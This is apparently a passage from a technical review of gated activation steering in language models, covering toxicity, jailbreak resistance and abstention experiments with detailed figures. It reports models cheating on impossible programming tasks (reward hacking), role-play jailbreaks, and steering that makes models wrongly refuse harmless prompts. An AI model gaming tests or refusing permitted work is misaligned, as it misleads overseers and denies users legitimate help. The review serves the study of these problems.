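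During generation, the gate has to score single tokens rather than whole comments. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested this on 2,000 posts in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic posts, a marked token scored higher than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, so the gate picks out the toxic part of a post only roughly. The test measures the gate's response to the toxic word itself, but to prevent that word, the gate must respond one token earlier, at the hidden state from which the model will choose it. A gate that responds only to the word itself can still affect what follows.

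### When the gate has no information

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that a poor gate does no harm, because DSAS then falls back to ordinary steering. To test this, they added random noise to the gate's training data on the smaller Qwen model. As the noise increased, the trade-off curve moved towards the curve for ungated CAA at about half strength.

The reason is that a logistic probe that finds no difference between two groups outputs the share of toxic examples in its training set. That share is 0.5 here, so every token gets

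h′ = h + 0.5αv

This is half-strength steering everywhere, including on benign text. The problem doesn't show on a plot that covers every value of α, because doubling α recovers the original curve, but an operator has to choose one value. If the operator sets α to 2, expecting the gate to protect benign text, a useless gate gives every benign token the full edit of ungated steering at strength 1. If α is 1, toxic tokens get only half the edit they need. The value of 0.5 comes from the balanced training set. With nine control sentences for every toxic one, a useless gate would apply a tenth of the edit.

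The noisy gates are a useful control because they steer every token by the same amount. The gap between their curve and the normal gate's curve therefore comes from information in the probe, which means DSAS does not do better simply because it steers less.

Noise can make a gate uninformative, but a gate can also give a wrong score with high confidence. Suppose many of the 32 toxic sentences mention parts of the body. The probe might then give a medical question a score of 0.9, and the question would get 90% of the edit. DSAS has no mechanism that would bring that score back to 0.5.

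One remedy for uninformative gates is to multiply the gate's value at each layer by max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the probe's accuracy on held-out training sentences. A layer whose probe has an accuracy of 0.75 then steers at half strength, and one at 0.5 doesn't steer at all, so a useless gate causes misses instead of false triggers. This version gave the same curve as ordinary DSAS, but needed a higher α to reach each point. The scaling can't correct the error on the medical question, though, because a probe that is accurate on sentences like its training data can still be wrong on others.

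An operator who wants less toxicity can raise α or give toxic examples more weight in training the gate. Raising α worked better. If extra weight multiplies the odds by 3, a score of 0.1 rises to 0.25 and a score of 0.9 rises to 0.96, so the edit more than doubles on the token that looks harmless and barely changes on the one that looks toxic. Raising α scales both edits by the same factor.

Another version of DSAS trains the gate and the LinEAS edit together. When training only rewarded making toxic sentences look non-toxic, the gate learned values close to 1 for everything, which is ungated steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the control sentences. Within the same budget, this version lowered toxicity on Gemma to 0.9%, less than any other method, but on the smaller Qwen model it did worse than separate training. The size of the penalty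 works much like a threshold. At the highest penalty on that Qwen model, MMLU accuracy was fully intact, but toxicity was 23.1%, barely below the 25.5% without steering.

### Gating single neurons

A false trigger in DSAS scales the whole edit up or down. GAPS, the method Fereidouni and colleagues propose, also selects which neurons to change (their term for the individual numbers in the hidden state). An error by the main gate then affects only the neurons that pass two further checks.

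The first check runs once, before deployment, and drops neurons that carry little information about toxicity. It calculates each neuron's AUROC for telling toxic from non-toxic examples and keeps the neurons that score more than seven standard deviations from chance. With 5,000 examples of each kind, these are the neurons with an AUROC below about 0.46 or above about 0.54.

The second check, run at every token, models a neuron's values as one bell curve on toxic text and another on non-toxic text. It steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. For example, if a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with equal spread, the check steers it at a value of 1.5 but not at 0.4.

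Fereidouni and colleagues added these checks to CAST and DSAS and compared them under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS experiment, although they scored MMLU by the probability of the correct option. These are the percentages of toxic continuations:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| CAST | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CAST + GAPS | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| DSAS | 3.5 | 4.1 |
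| DSAS + GAPS | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The best result, on Gemma with DSAS, is an 86% reduction compared with DSAS alone. In the other three cases the reduction is 40% to 43%, which is probably a better guide to what to expect. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the seven-deviation threshold on the Gemma experiment that gave the best result, but thresholds from five to nine all gave between 0.4% and 0.7%, so this choice explains little of the gain, most of which came from the check at every token.

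GAPS changes the edit as well as the gate, because removing neurons alters the steering vector's direction. Fereidouni and colleagues didn't test the neuron checks without CAST or DSAS, so it is unclear how much the main gate contributes once the checks are added.

Their experiment also independently tests DSAS, though with steering at a single layer. On both models, DSAS had lower perplexity than ungated steering at the same toxicity, which supports the original result. The evidence on MMLU was weaker because, on Qwen, all methods did about equally well over most of the range.

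### Edits that shrink to zero at the threshold

Activation capping combines a closed state with a gradual edit. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used it to stop chat models from slipping into harmful characters. Their steering vector v is the average hidden state of a model acting as its usual assistant minus the average when it plays other roles. The edit raises the hidden state's component along v to a minimum τ:

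h′ = h − min(v · h − τ, 0)v

If v has length 1 and τ is 5, a hidden state with a component of 7 along v stays as it is, one at 4.9 moves by 0.1, and one at 2 moves by 3. An on-off gate would move the last two by the same amount. With capping, a false trigger just past the threshold barely changes the hidden state.

MERA uses the same principle. According to *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), it steers only when a threshold is crossed, and steers more strongly as the probe's predicted error grows. For a linear probe, the smallest edit that brings the score down to the threshold removes only the part above the threshold, so it acts as a cap along the probe's direction.

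Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. But they chose the layers and the threshold for the best trade-off on these same kinds of test, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. The threshold was also close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. Perhaps half of those responses fall below it, which would make false triggers common but mostly tiny.

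That comparison lacks ungated steering on the same benchmarks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compares capping with ungated steering along the same direction, but for a different behaviour, cheating on programming tasks. Without steering, Qwen3.5-27B cheated in 27% of runs on impossible tasks and solved 75% of the ordinary versions. One cap setting lowered cheating to 3%, with a solve rate of 77%. The weakest ungated edit also lowered cheating to 3%, with a solve rate of 72%. Stronger settings of both methods eliminated cheating, with solve rates between 70% and 77%.

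Capping changed the hidden states less but brought no clear gain in capability. However, 60 runs per setting were too few to reliably detect a difference of ten points. On 309 everyday prompts, where Meek and colleagues trained a separate vector for each method, ungated steering did better. It lowered cheating from 42% to 12%, with 6% of answers broken, while the strongest cap lowered it to 18%, with 8% broken.

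A cap can also trigger on whole groups of benign inputs if its threshold was set using different text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) checked the English threshold for Qwen 3 32B against 30 other languages. In all 30, the model's average state when answering ordinary questions was below the threshold, so the cap would edit it. The edit would be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how the edits affect the answers, and the edits may have some benefit because models tend to be less safe in those languages. They suggest that operators may need a separate threshold for each language.

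## One edit early in the reasoning: the REACT experiment

DSAS and activation capping can edit the hidden state at every token. REACT, which Zhang and colleagues designed for reasoning models, makes at most one edit per answer. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and REACT's edit adds a vector at the third token of that thinking. Zhang and colleagues ran the same edit with and without its gate on the same prompts, so their experiment directly measures how much damage the gate prevents and how much of the edit's benefit it loses.

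### The edit

The main model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its larger R1 model. To build the steering vector v, Zhang and colleagues took 170 harmful requests, each with one safe and one unsafe text of reasoning and answer. They subtracted the average hidden state of the unsafe texts from that of the safe ones, at the third reasoning token and layer 20. In 123 of the pairs the first three tokens are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the other 47. They then refined v on 32 of the pairs, in effect minimising

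N(safe) − N(unsafe) + 0.01 |v|²/d

N is the average of −ln p over the reasoning tokens after the edit, where p is the probability the model gives each token, and d is the number of entries in the hidden state. Lowering N(safe) makes the safe reasoning more likely, raising N(unsafe) makes the unsafe reasoning less likely, and the last term keeps v short. Without the N(unsafe) term, ungated steering produced safe outputs on 38% of the main test set instead of 79%.

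This model's reasoning on harmful requests usually begins "Okay, so I". The edit changed "I" to "the" in 256 of the 272 pairs of outputs checked. Inserting "the" by hand, without the edit, produced about 98% of the gain in safe outputs, while making the edit but forcing the original word produced almost none. If a false trigger works the same way, it changes one early word of a harmless answer and the model writes the rest without further edits, which may explain why false triggers do fairly little damage.

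### The gate and its threshold

Zhang and colleagues trained the gate separately, on 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests. For each request, the model wrote three tokens of reasoning, and they recorded the unedited hidden state h at the third. The gate's score is

s(h) = (h − c) · w, with w = (m₁ − m₀)/|m₁ − m₀|

where m₁ and m₀ are the average states for harmful and harmless training requests, and c is the average of all of them. The score measures how far the state lies towards the harmful side.

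They used 720 of the requests to compute w and the other 180, the development set, to choose the threshold with the highest recall at a false trigger rate of no more than 5%. The development set had 90 harmless requests, so this limit allowed at most four false triggers. The chosen threshold produced four and caught 87 of the 90 harmful requests.

Four false triggers in 90 are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 11%. The rate on the 500 harmless test prompts was 4.67%, close to the earlier 4.4%, so the threshold worked about as well on them.

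### Six versions of the model

The test used 1,223 prompts: 273 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, 450 harmful requests derived from Sorry-Bench, and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. StrongREJECT is the more independent test, because the requests used to build the steering vector come from the same source as the Sorry-Bench ones. Six versions of the model answered every prompt with three random seeds, producing 22,014 outputs.

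Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified the reasoning and the answer separately, and an output counted as safe only if both passed. GPT-4o mini scored the responses to the harmless prompts for refusals and for usefulness out of 100. The table gives averages and standard deviations across the seeds.

| Version | Safe, StrongREJECT (%) | Safe, Sorry-Bench (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Usefulness | False triggers (%) |
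|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.06 ± 1.29 | 47.48 ± 1.30 | 5.33 ± 0.42 | 91.96 ± 0.51 | – |
| Ungated edit | 82.05 ± 4.03 | 75.11 ± 0.38 | 10.67 ± 0.90 | 87.35 ± 0.68 | 100 |
| Gated edit (REACT) | 82.05 ± 4.03 | 74.96 ± 0.46 | 5.40 ± 0.35 | 91.86 ± 0.45 | 4.67 ± 0.42 |
| Gated edit at end of prompt | 71.31 ± 3.05 | 69.85 ± 0.64 | 5.47 ± 0.46 | 91.80 ± 0.51 | 0.80 |
| CAST, adapted | 65.08 ± 0.85 | 70.00 ± 1.46 | 5.47 ± 0.46 | 91.80 ± 0.62 | 1.20 |
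| AlphaSteer, adapted | 31.87 ± 0.63 | 47.63 ± 1.86 | 5.60 ± 0.69 | 92.05 ± 0.26 | – |

On StrongREJECT, the gated and ungated outputs were identical token for token, so the gate kept 100% of the effect. On Sorry-Bench, it kept 27.48 of 27.63 points, or 99.5%. The gate also removed 98.7% of the added refusals of harmless prompts and 97.8% of the loss in usefulness.

Identical outputs also mean that gate misses did not reduce safety on StrongREJECT. The 147 of 819 gated outputs that were still not safe are therefore steering failures, and a better gate would not fix them.

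A person labelled 100 pairs of outputs from each harmful set, and the share judged safe also rose, from 33% to 87% on StrongREJECT and from 41% to 63% on the Sorry-Bench requests.

### What 70 false triggers cost

Over the three seeds, the model refused 80 of 1,500 harmless prompts without steering, 160 with ungated steering and 81 with gated steering. The gate fired 70 times. Ungated steering added 80 refusals across the 1,500 prompts, so if the edit had the same average effect on the prompts where the gate fired, it would add about 3.7 refusals (70 × 80/1,500). That would raise the refusal rate by 0.25 percentage points, but the observed increase was 0.07. By the same calculation, usefulness would fall by 0.22 points, but it fell by 0.10.

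These differences are smaller than the spread between seeds, which is about 0.4 points for refusals and 0.5 for usefulness. That spread overstates the uncertainty, because the gate stayed closed for 1,430 answers, which were identical to the unsteered ones, and only the other 70 could differ. But the gate probably fired on many of the same prompts with each seed, and getting one extra refusal when about four were expected could easily be luck. The result is consistent with the prediction but too small to show that false triggers do less harm than average.

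Refusals are also a weak test of this gate, because the ungated edit turned only about one in 19 harmless answers into a refusal. Even a gate that fired at random on half of all harmless prompts would raise the refusal rate across all of them by only 2.7 percentage points. In the original CAST experiment, by contrast, ungated steering made most models refuse nearly everything.

The 5% cap on false triggers was looser than necessary. With a 1% cap, the gate fired on harmless prompts 11 times instead of 70, and the share of safe outputs on both harmful sets stayed the same. Choosing the highest recall under the 5% cap had led to more false triggers with no benefit on the test prompts.

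The gate can also use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning starts. In a run with one seed, this lowered false triggers from 4.6% to 0.8%. The edit still happened at the third reasoning token, and the safe share fell by less than half a percentage point on each harmful set. Layer 20 also had the most false triggers of the five layers Zhang and colleagues tried. At layer 25, the rate was 1.0%, and the gate still kept the whole effect.

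The experiment doesn't compare gated steering with weaker ungated steering that does equally little damage. Halving the strength of the ungated edit kept about 96% of its gain on StrongREJECT, but Zhang and colleagues ran that test only on harmful prompts. If the half-strength edit causes few wrong refusals, the gate adds less than the table suggests.

### The CAST and AlphaSteer adaptations

Zhang and colleagues fitted CAST and AlphaSteer to the same model with the same training data, and they warn that their versions adapt the published methods rather than reproduce them. For example, their CAST uses the 170 pairs of safe and unsafe texts where Lee and colleagues used refusing and compliant openings.

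The adapted CAST reached 65% safe outputs on StrongREJECT, 17 points below REACT, but had fewer false triggers. The experiment didn't include an ungated version of CAST's edit, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from missed cases and how much from weaker steering.

AlphaSteer barely changed the model's behaviour, although it stopped over 90% of jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B in Sheng and colleagues' experiment. A shortage of harmless training prompts is unlikely to be the cause, because in their experiment a shortage made ordinary answers worse but did not increase the number of successful attacks.

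The choice of strength is a more plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues ruled out any strength that raised unsafe or malformed outputs on harmless development requests by more than one percentage point. There were only 90 such requests, so a single extra malformed output, or 1.1 points, could disqualify a strength. They chose 0.2, while Sheng and colleagues used 0.5 on their Llama model, though the values aren't strictly comparable because the models and vectors differ. Sheng and colleagues had cautioned that AlphaSteer's effect on large reasoning models was unknown.

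The gated edit at the end of the prompt came closest to REACT. In a separate run with one seed, REACT led the gated edit by 2.6 points on StrongREJECT, with a 95% interval from −4 to +9. Waiting to edit until the reasoning starts may therefore bring little advantage.

### The gate that failed at the fifth token

Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate edit and gate for each of the first five reasoning tokens. A gate qualified only if it caught at least 60% of the harmful development requests within the 5% cap. Each entry gives its recall, then its false-trigger rate, in per cent:

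| Reasoning token | 1.5B model | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81.1 / 4.4 | 94.4 / 3.3 | 60.0 / 2.2 |
| Second | 95.6 / 2.2 | 96.7 / 4.4 | 100.0 / 4.4 |
| Third | 93.3 / 4.4 | 94.4 / 4.4 | 96.7 / 4.4 |
| Fourth | 63.3 / 3.3 | 76.7 / 3.3 | 93.3 / 4.4 |
| Fifth | 18.9 / 1.1 | 38.9 / 4.4 | 32.2 / 1.1 |

The fifth-token gate failed on all three models. The failure is clearest on the 7B model because the ungated edit at that token still worked there. It raised the share of safe outputs by 11.6 points on StrongREJECT and 8.4 points on the Sorry-Bench requests. The gate fired on 62% and 37% of these requests, respectively, and kept only about 51% and 30% of the effect. Firing on the same number of harmful requests at random would have kept slightly more.

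Information about harm was still present at the fifth token. Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes to predict whether an output would be unsafe. On the 8B model, these probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on StrongREJECT at the fifth token, compared with 0.65 at the end of the prompt. The gate's simple difference of averages may have picked up wording instead of harm, since the model's fifth token varies much more than the four before it.

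At the fourth token, the 8B model's gate fired on more than 99% of StrongREJECT requests, but the edit added no safe outputs on average. Replacing the edit's vector with the one from the third token, at the same strength, produced a gain of 45 points.

### Other models

Zhang and colleagues used only one seed when they tested the third-token edit on harmless prompts with the 1.5B and 7B models. Each entry gives the percentages without steering, with the ungated edit and with the gated edit. The last column is derived.

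| Model | Safe, StrongREJECT | Safe, Sorry-Bench | Harmless prompts refused | Effect kept on the two harmful sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8.4 / 28.6 / 27.5 | 27.8 / 42.4 / 41.3 | 7.2 / 14.6 / 7.2 | 95% and 92% |
| 7B | 22.0 / 59.7 / 59.3 | 40.4 / 68.0 / 67.1 | 9.0 / 15.8 / 9.0 | 99% and 97% |

In both models, the gate removed the whole increase in wrong refusals and nearly all the loss in usefulness. But much of the smaller model's safety gain on StrongREJECT may only reflect a drop in malformed outputs, such as those where the reasoning never ended, which don't count as safe. Malformed outputs fell from 15.8% without steering to 3.3% with gated steering, while unsafe outputs fell only from 75.8% to 69.2%. The drop in malformed outputs therefore matches about two-thirds of the 19-point safety gain.

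Ungated steering also lowered this model's rate of malformed outputs on harmless prompts from 7.6% to 3.2%. With the gate, the rate was 7.4%, so gating removed this benefit along with the harmful side effects.

All three models are easy to improve because they comply with many harmful requests. Qwen3-8B gave safe outputs to about 80% of StrongREJECT requests without any edit, and an ungated third-token edit added only 2 points in a single-seed run.

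### Only short, ordinary requests

The 500 harmless prompts are all short, and 173 of them lack the text they refer to, such as "Rewrite the following sentence" with no sentence after it. All versions of the model received the same prompts, but some of the refusals may be reasonable replies to an impossible task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the set doesn't test maths, programming or harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones. Maths problems triggered the CAST gate in Sheng and colleagues' experiment.

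A gate can become useless on text unlike its training examples. In *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), a per-token gate built from short conclusion sentences fired on 98% of tokens in a fallacy-identification task, which made it almost the same as ungated steering.

A probe with a low false-trigger rate on Alpaca can still have a high one on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Tsatsos (2026) trained harmfulness probes on four base models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The probes flagged at most 3% of Alpaca instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful. On the distilled reasoning versions of those models, including the 8B model in the REACT experiment, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these requests.

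REACT's gate has different training data and a different threshold, so it could fire on such requests more or less often. If it fired on 40% of them and the edit affected them as it did Alpaca instructions, wrong refusals would rise by about 2 percentage points. If the edit instead affected them as it did StrongREJECT requests, where refusals rose by 40 points in a run with one seed, the increase would be about 16 points.

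## Teaching a model to say "I don't know": gates on PopQA

Steering can also make a model abstain, which means saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. The target inputs are questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, so the same question can be a target for one model and benign for another. A false trigger can make the model withhold a correct answer, and a miss leaves a wrong answer in place.

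Ungated steering produces unwanted abstentions along with the wanted ones. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built a steering vector from pairs of questions such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. At some middle layers of Qwen 3 4B, adding the vector made the model abstain more often on questions about invented things, but also on questions it could answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that ungated steering also made a model give up on math problems it could solve. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much a gate reduces unwanted abstentions on factual questions.

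### Sorting questions by how the model answers them

PopQA is a dataset of short factual questions, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. Sadeghi and Becker drew 1,000 questions from each of four levels of popularity and gave all 4,000 to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompt allowed the reply "I don't know" and included an example of that reply to a question about an invented person's father.

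Each model answered every question six times, first by always choosing the most probable next token and then five times with random sampling. A question counts as correct if the first answer is right. If all six answers are wrong, the first answer is an uncertain error when at most two of the five samples repeat it, and a confident error when at least four do.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
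| Correct answers | 845 | 472 | 644 |
| Uncertain errors | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident errors | 259 | 83 | 576 |

Most of the other questions are ones on which the model abstained without any steering, which happened 57% to 78% of the time.

To build the steering vector v, Sadeghi and Becker recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They took the average state for questions where none of the six answers was correct and subtracted the average for questions where at least one was. The edit adds v from that token onwards, scaled to a tenth of the hidden state's length, or a hundredth in Gemma, whose hidden states are much longer.

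The gate's probe uses a different direction:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

Σ measures how much hidden states vary among questions with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and λ limits the size of the correction. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, with v = (2, 2) and within-label variances of 9 and 1. With λ = 5, the weights are 2/14 and 2/6, so the second number, which varies less, counts more than twice as much as the first. The resulting direction is better for detecting the difference but can be worse for steering. In Llama, using it for steering as well raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 percentage points, compared with 44 for v. The two directions did about equally well in Qwen and Gemma.

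The probe's AUROC of 0.915 to 0.945 overstates how well it works as a gate. Llama already abstained on 82% of the questions with no correct answer, Qwen on 92% and Gemma on 68%. Recognising these questions raises the AUROC, but firing on them achieves little because the models usually say "I don't know" without steering.

### Ungated steering: gains and costs

Without a gate, steering raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. On questions the models had answered correctly, it raised abstention by 7, 3 and 1 points.

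Steering Llama replaced 80 uncertain errors with abstentions but lost 63 correct answers. The percentages make this tradeoff look more favorable because Llama has nearly five times as many correct answers as uncertain errors.

Abstention on confident errors rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. These are steering failures, so a better detector would not help. Stronger steering would not help either, because at four times the strength, Llama's abstention rate rose by 40 points on its confident errors but also by 33 points on its correct answers.

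Some of the gain on uncertain errors doesn't depend on which vector is used. A random direction with the same effect on neutral text raised abstention on these errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, probably because almost any disturbance can change an answer that the model only slightly preferred.

### The test fixed in advance

The gate fires if a question's probe score is higher than those of 90% of the correctly answered questions used to set the threshold. Before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided that the gate would pass if it kept at least 80% of ungated steering's gain on uncertain errors and did at most half as much harm to correct answers. The table's counts of uncertain errors are calculated from percentages.

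| Model | Uncertain errors avoided, ungated / gated | Correct answers lost, ungated / gated | Gain kept | Cost paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 80 / 52 | 63 / 21 | 65% | 33% | Fails |
| Qwen | 37 / 31 | 14 / 4 | 84% | 29% | Passes |
| Gemma | 60 / 57 | 5 / 4 | 95% | 80% | Fails |

In Llama, the gate prevented two-thirds of the loss in correct answers but gave up too much of steering's gain. In Gemma, it kept nearly all the gain, but steering without the gate had lost only five correct answers. The gate reduced that to four, so the result of 80% rests on a single answer. To pass, the gated model could have lost no more than two.

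Passing the test also doesn't show whether a gate is worth using. Suppose avoiding an uncertain error is worth as much as keeping a correct answer, and ignore all other errors. Compared with ungated steering, the gate then raises the net benefit from 17 answers (80 − 63) to 31 in Llama and from 23 to 27 in Qwen, but lowers it from 55 to 53 in Gemma. By this measure, the gate helps most in Llama, where it failed the test.

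That conclusion depends on how bad a wrong answer is. In Llama, the gate saves 42 correct answers and lets through 28 uncertain errors that ungated steering would have avoided. If avoiding an error is worth more than 1.5 correct answers, ungated steering is the better choice.

### No threshold rescues Llama

Sadeghi and Becker calculated the results for other thresholds from the saved steered and unsteered answers. These had matched the real gated run on 99.7% to 100% of the questions. Each threshold below is a percentile of the scores of correctly answered questions, so a higher percentile is stricter. Each entry gives the percentage of steering's gain that was kept, then the percentage of its harm that remained.

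| Threshold | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 91 / 63 | 95 / 64 | 98 / 100 |
| 80th | 86 / 59 | 97 / 57 | 98 / 100 |
| 85th | 79 / 54 | 92 / 43 | 98 / 80 |
| 90th | 70 / 41 | 86 / 36 | 98 / 80 |
| 95th | 61 / 22 | 81 / 36 | 92 / 80 |
| 97.5th | 54 / 19 | 59 / 29 | 87 / 60 |

(The 90th-percentile row differs slightly from the main result because Sadeghi and Becker calculated the original threshold on a smaller set of questions.)

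In Llama, any threshold lenient enough to keep 80% of the gain from steering also keeps more than half of the loss in correct answers. Qwen passes at thresholds from the 85th to the 95th percentile, so its result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of threshold. Gemma fails at every threshold, but its result is imprecise because each correct answer changes the measured loss by 20 percentage points.

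The small mismatch between real and reconstructed answers matters most for Qwen, where it affects about 14 questions, which is also how many correct answers ungated steering lost. If these questions are spread evenly over the dataset, Qwen had answered only one or two of them correctly. The gated model lost four correct answers and could have lost seven and still passed, so the result would probably hold.

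### False triggers fall on fragile answers

The same table can be used to estimate the harm from a false trigger. At the 90th percentile, the gate should fire on about 10% of correctly answered questions. If steering harmed those questions as much as the average correctly answered question, gated steering would do about 10% as much harm as ungated steering. It did 41% as much in Llama and 36% in Qwen, so a false trigger did roughly four times the average harm.

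In Llama, 10% of the correct answers is about 85 questions, and the model lost about 26 of them. Nearly a third of false triggers therefore led to an abstention, compared with 7% when all correct answers were steered. With the threshold at the 97.5th percentile, more than half did.

This is probably because the probe responds to questions on which the model is close to abstaining, so the correct answers it wrongly flags tend to be ones that slight steering can change to "I don't know". A stricter gate still loses fewer correct answers, but the reduction is much smaller than the fall in false triggers would suggest, because the remaining false triggers are the most damaging. In the REACT experiment, by contrast, the false triggers were too few and too mild to show whether they did more harm than average.

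### Using the model's uncertainty as the gate

As a control, Sadeghi and Becker replaced the probe with a gate that ignores the hidden states and uses only the entropy of the first answer token:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and p is the probability the model gives to each. The entropy H is 0.06 if one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, and 0.69 if two tokens have 50% each. The gate fires when H is higher than for 90% of correctly answered questions.

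| Model | Gain kept, probe / entropy | Cost paid, probe / entropy | Entropy gate's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 65% / 90% | 33% / 46% | Passes |
| Qwen | 84% / 76% | 29% / 43% | Fails |
| Gemma | 95% / 98% | 80% / 80% | Fails |

The entropy gate therefore passed only in Llama, and the probe gate only in Qwen. The threshold sweep shows that the choice of thresholds doesn't fully explain this difference. In Llama, when each gate keeps about 90% of the gain, the probe gate causes 63% of the harm and the entropy gate 46%. In Qwen, when each gate causes 43% of the harm, the probe gate keeps 92% of the gain and the entropy gate 76%.

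AUROC would have been a poor guide for choosing between the probe and entropy gates. In Llama, the probe's AUROC for separating questions with no correct answer from the rest was 0.15 higher than the entropy's, but the entropy gate worked better. In Qwen, the two AUROCs were about equal, but the probe gate worked better.

The test also favors entropy, because uncertain errors are defined as wrong answers that change from sample to sample, and having several likely first tokens is one cause of such changes. Entropy separated uncertain from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe.

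In Llama, the entropy gate fired on only 78% of the uncertain errors but kept 90% of the gain. Steering would not have changed most of the errors the gate missed. The same happened in Qwen, where the gate fired on 63% of the uncertain errors and kept 76% of the gain, and in Gemma, where the figures were 88% and 98%.

### Weaker steering at the same cost

Sadeghi and Becker estimated how much ungated steering would raise abstention on uncertain errors if it were weakened until it lost only as many correct answers as steering with the probe gate. In Llama, steering with the gate raised abstention on these errors by 29 percentage points, compared with an estimated 25 for the weakened ungated steering. The gains were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma.

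The gate can do better in this comparison in all three models and still fail the preset test in two of them, because the comparison and the test use different baselines. These percentages of the full ungated gain were calculated from the results. The random gate is a calculated baseline that fires often enough to do the same amount of harm as the actual gate.

| Model | Cost paid | Random gate | Weaker ungated steering | Probe gate |
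|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 33% | 33% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen | 29% | 29% | 41% | 84% |
| Gemma | 80% | 80% | 82% | 95% |

In Llama, the gate keeps 65% of the gain, compared with 56% for weaker steering, so it improves the trade-off. It still misses the 80% threshold, a round number that Sadeghi and Becker chose without considering what weaker steering could do. In Gemma, the gate also keeps more of the gain than weaker steering does, but it fails the other half of the test, which concerns only side effects.

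The lead is large only in Qwen, at about 16 uncertain errors out of 123, compared with about 7 out of 180 in Llama and 8 out of 328 in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker give no margins of error for these differences. The Gemma comparison also depends on the strength at which ungated steering would lose four correct answers instead of five, and five losses are too few to estimate that strength precisely. All the steering towards "unknown" was done at one layer per model, so using another layer might change any of these conclusions.

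### Abstaining on questions about images

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, applied a graded gate to LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. The aim was to make it choose the option "Unanswerable" when the image supports none of the other answers. Their edit adds three sparse autoencoder features that are active when the model abstains and subtracts three that are active when it commits to an answer. Its strength depends on

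g = σ((u − τ)/T)

where σ is the logistic function and u is the average activation of the three abstention features at the end of the prompt. The midpoint τ lies halfway between the average u for abstentions and for answers in the training data, and T is a quarter of the gap between those averages. An input with the average u for abstentions therefore gets σ(2), or 88%, of the edit, and one with the average u for answers gets 12%. As with DSAS, the gate never closes completely.

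Its training data may also make it miss the inputs that most need steering. Hasanov and colleagues found the abstention features using unanswerable questions on which the unsteered model had already abstained. An unanswerable question that the model answers may activate these features less, and so get less of the edit.

On UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, gated steering raised correct abstentions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. Hasanov and colleagues compared gated with uniform steering while choosing their settings, and all their final settings use the gate. They publish no scores for uniform steering, so how much the gate contributed is unknown.

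The nearest substitute is a simpler control with no detector, which adds a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option on every question. With the constant at 1, accuracy on answerable questions was 31.2%, about the same as with gated steering, and the model correctly abstained on 43.3% of unanswerable ones, 7 points less than with gated steering. With the constant at 2, accuracy on answerable questions was 29.4% and correct abstention was 53.8%, compared with 29.5% and 54.4% for a stronger version of gated steering. At that accuracy, the gate and the sparse features together added less than a point of correct abstention.

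The best detector again depended on the kind of question. In one benchmark, Hasanov and colleagues gave credit only if the model answered a question correctly and abstained on an unanswerable version of it. When the unanswerable version paired the question with an unsuitable image, gated steering scored 57.6%, and the best method based on the model's uncertainty scored 54.9%. When the unanswerable version only lacked the correct option, gated steering scored 30.2%, and rejecting answers the model gave a low probability scored 41.3%.

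Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did test their method with and without a gate in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, though on a different problem. Small changes to an image, such as a slight shift in exposure, can change a model's answer, and their edit is meant to restore the original one. The gate fires when the two most probable next tokens have similar probabilities. In their tests, adding the gate improved the balance between restoring changed answers and leaving stable ones alone.

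Jung and colleagues also compared the tokens where a changed answer departed from the original with the other tokens in the same answers. The gap between the top two probabilities was below 0.3 for 93.0% of the departing tokens and 11.7% of the others. Because there were 2,775 departing tokens and 88,071 others, a gate that fires when the gap is below 0.3 would fire wrongly about four times for every correct firing.

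## Gates that act during reasoning: one success and one null result

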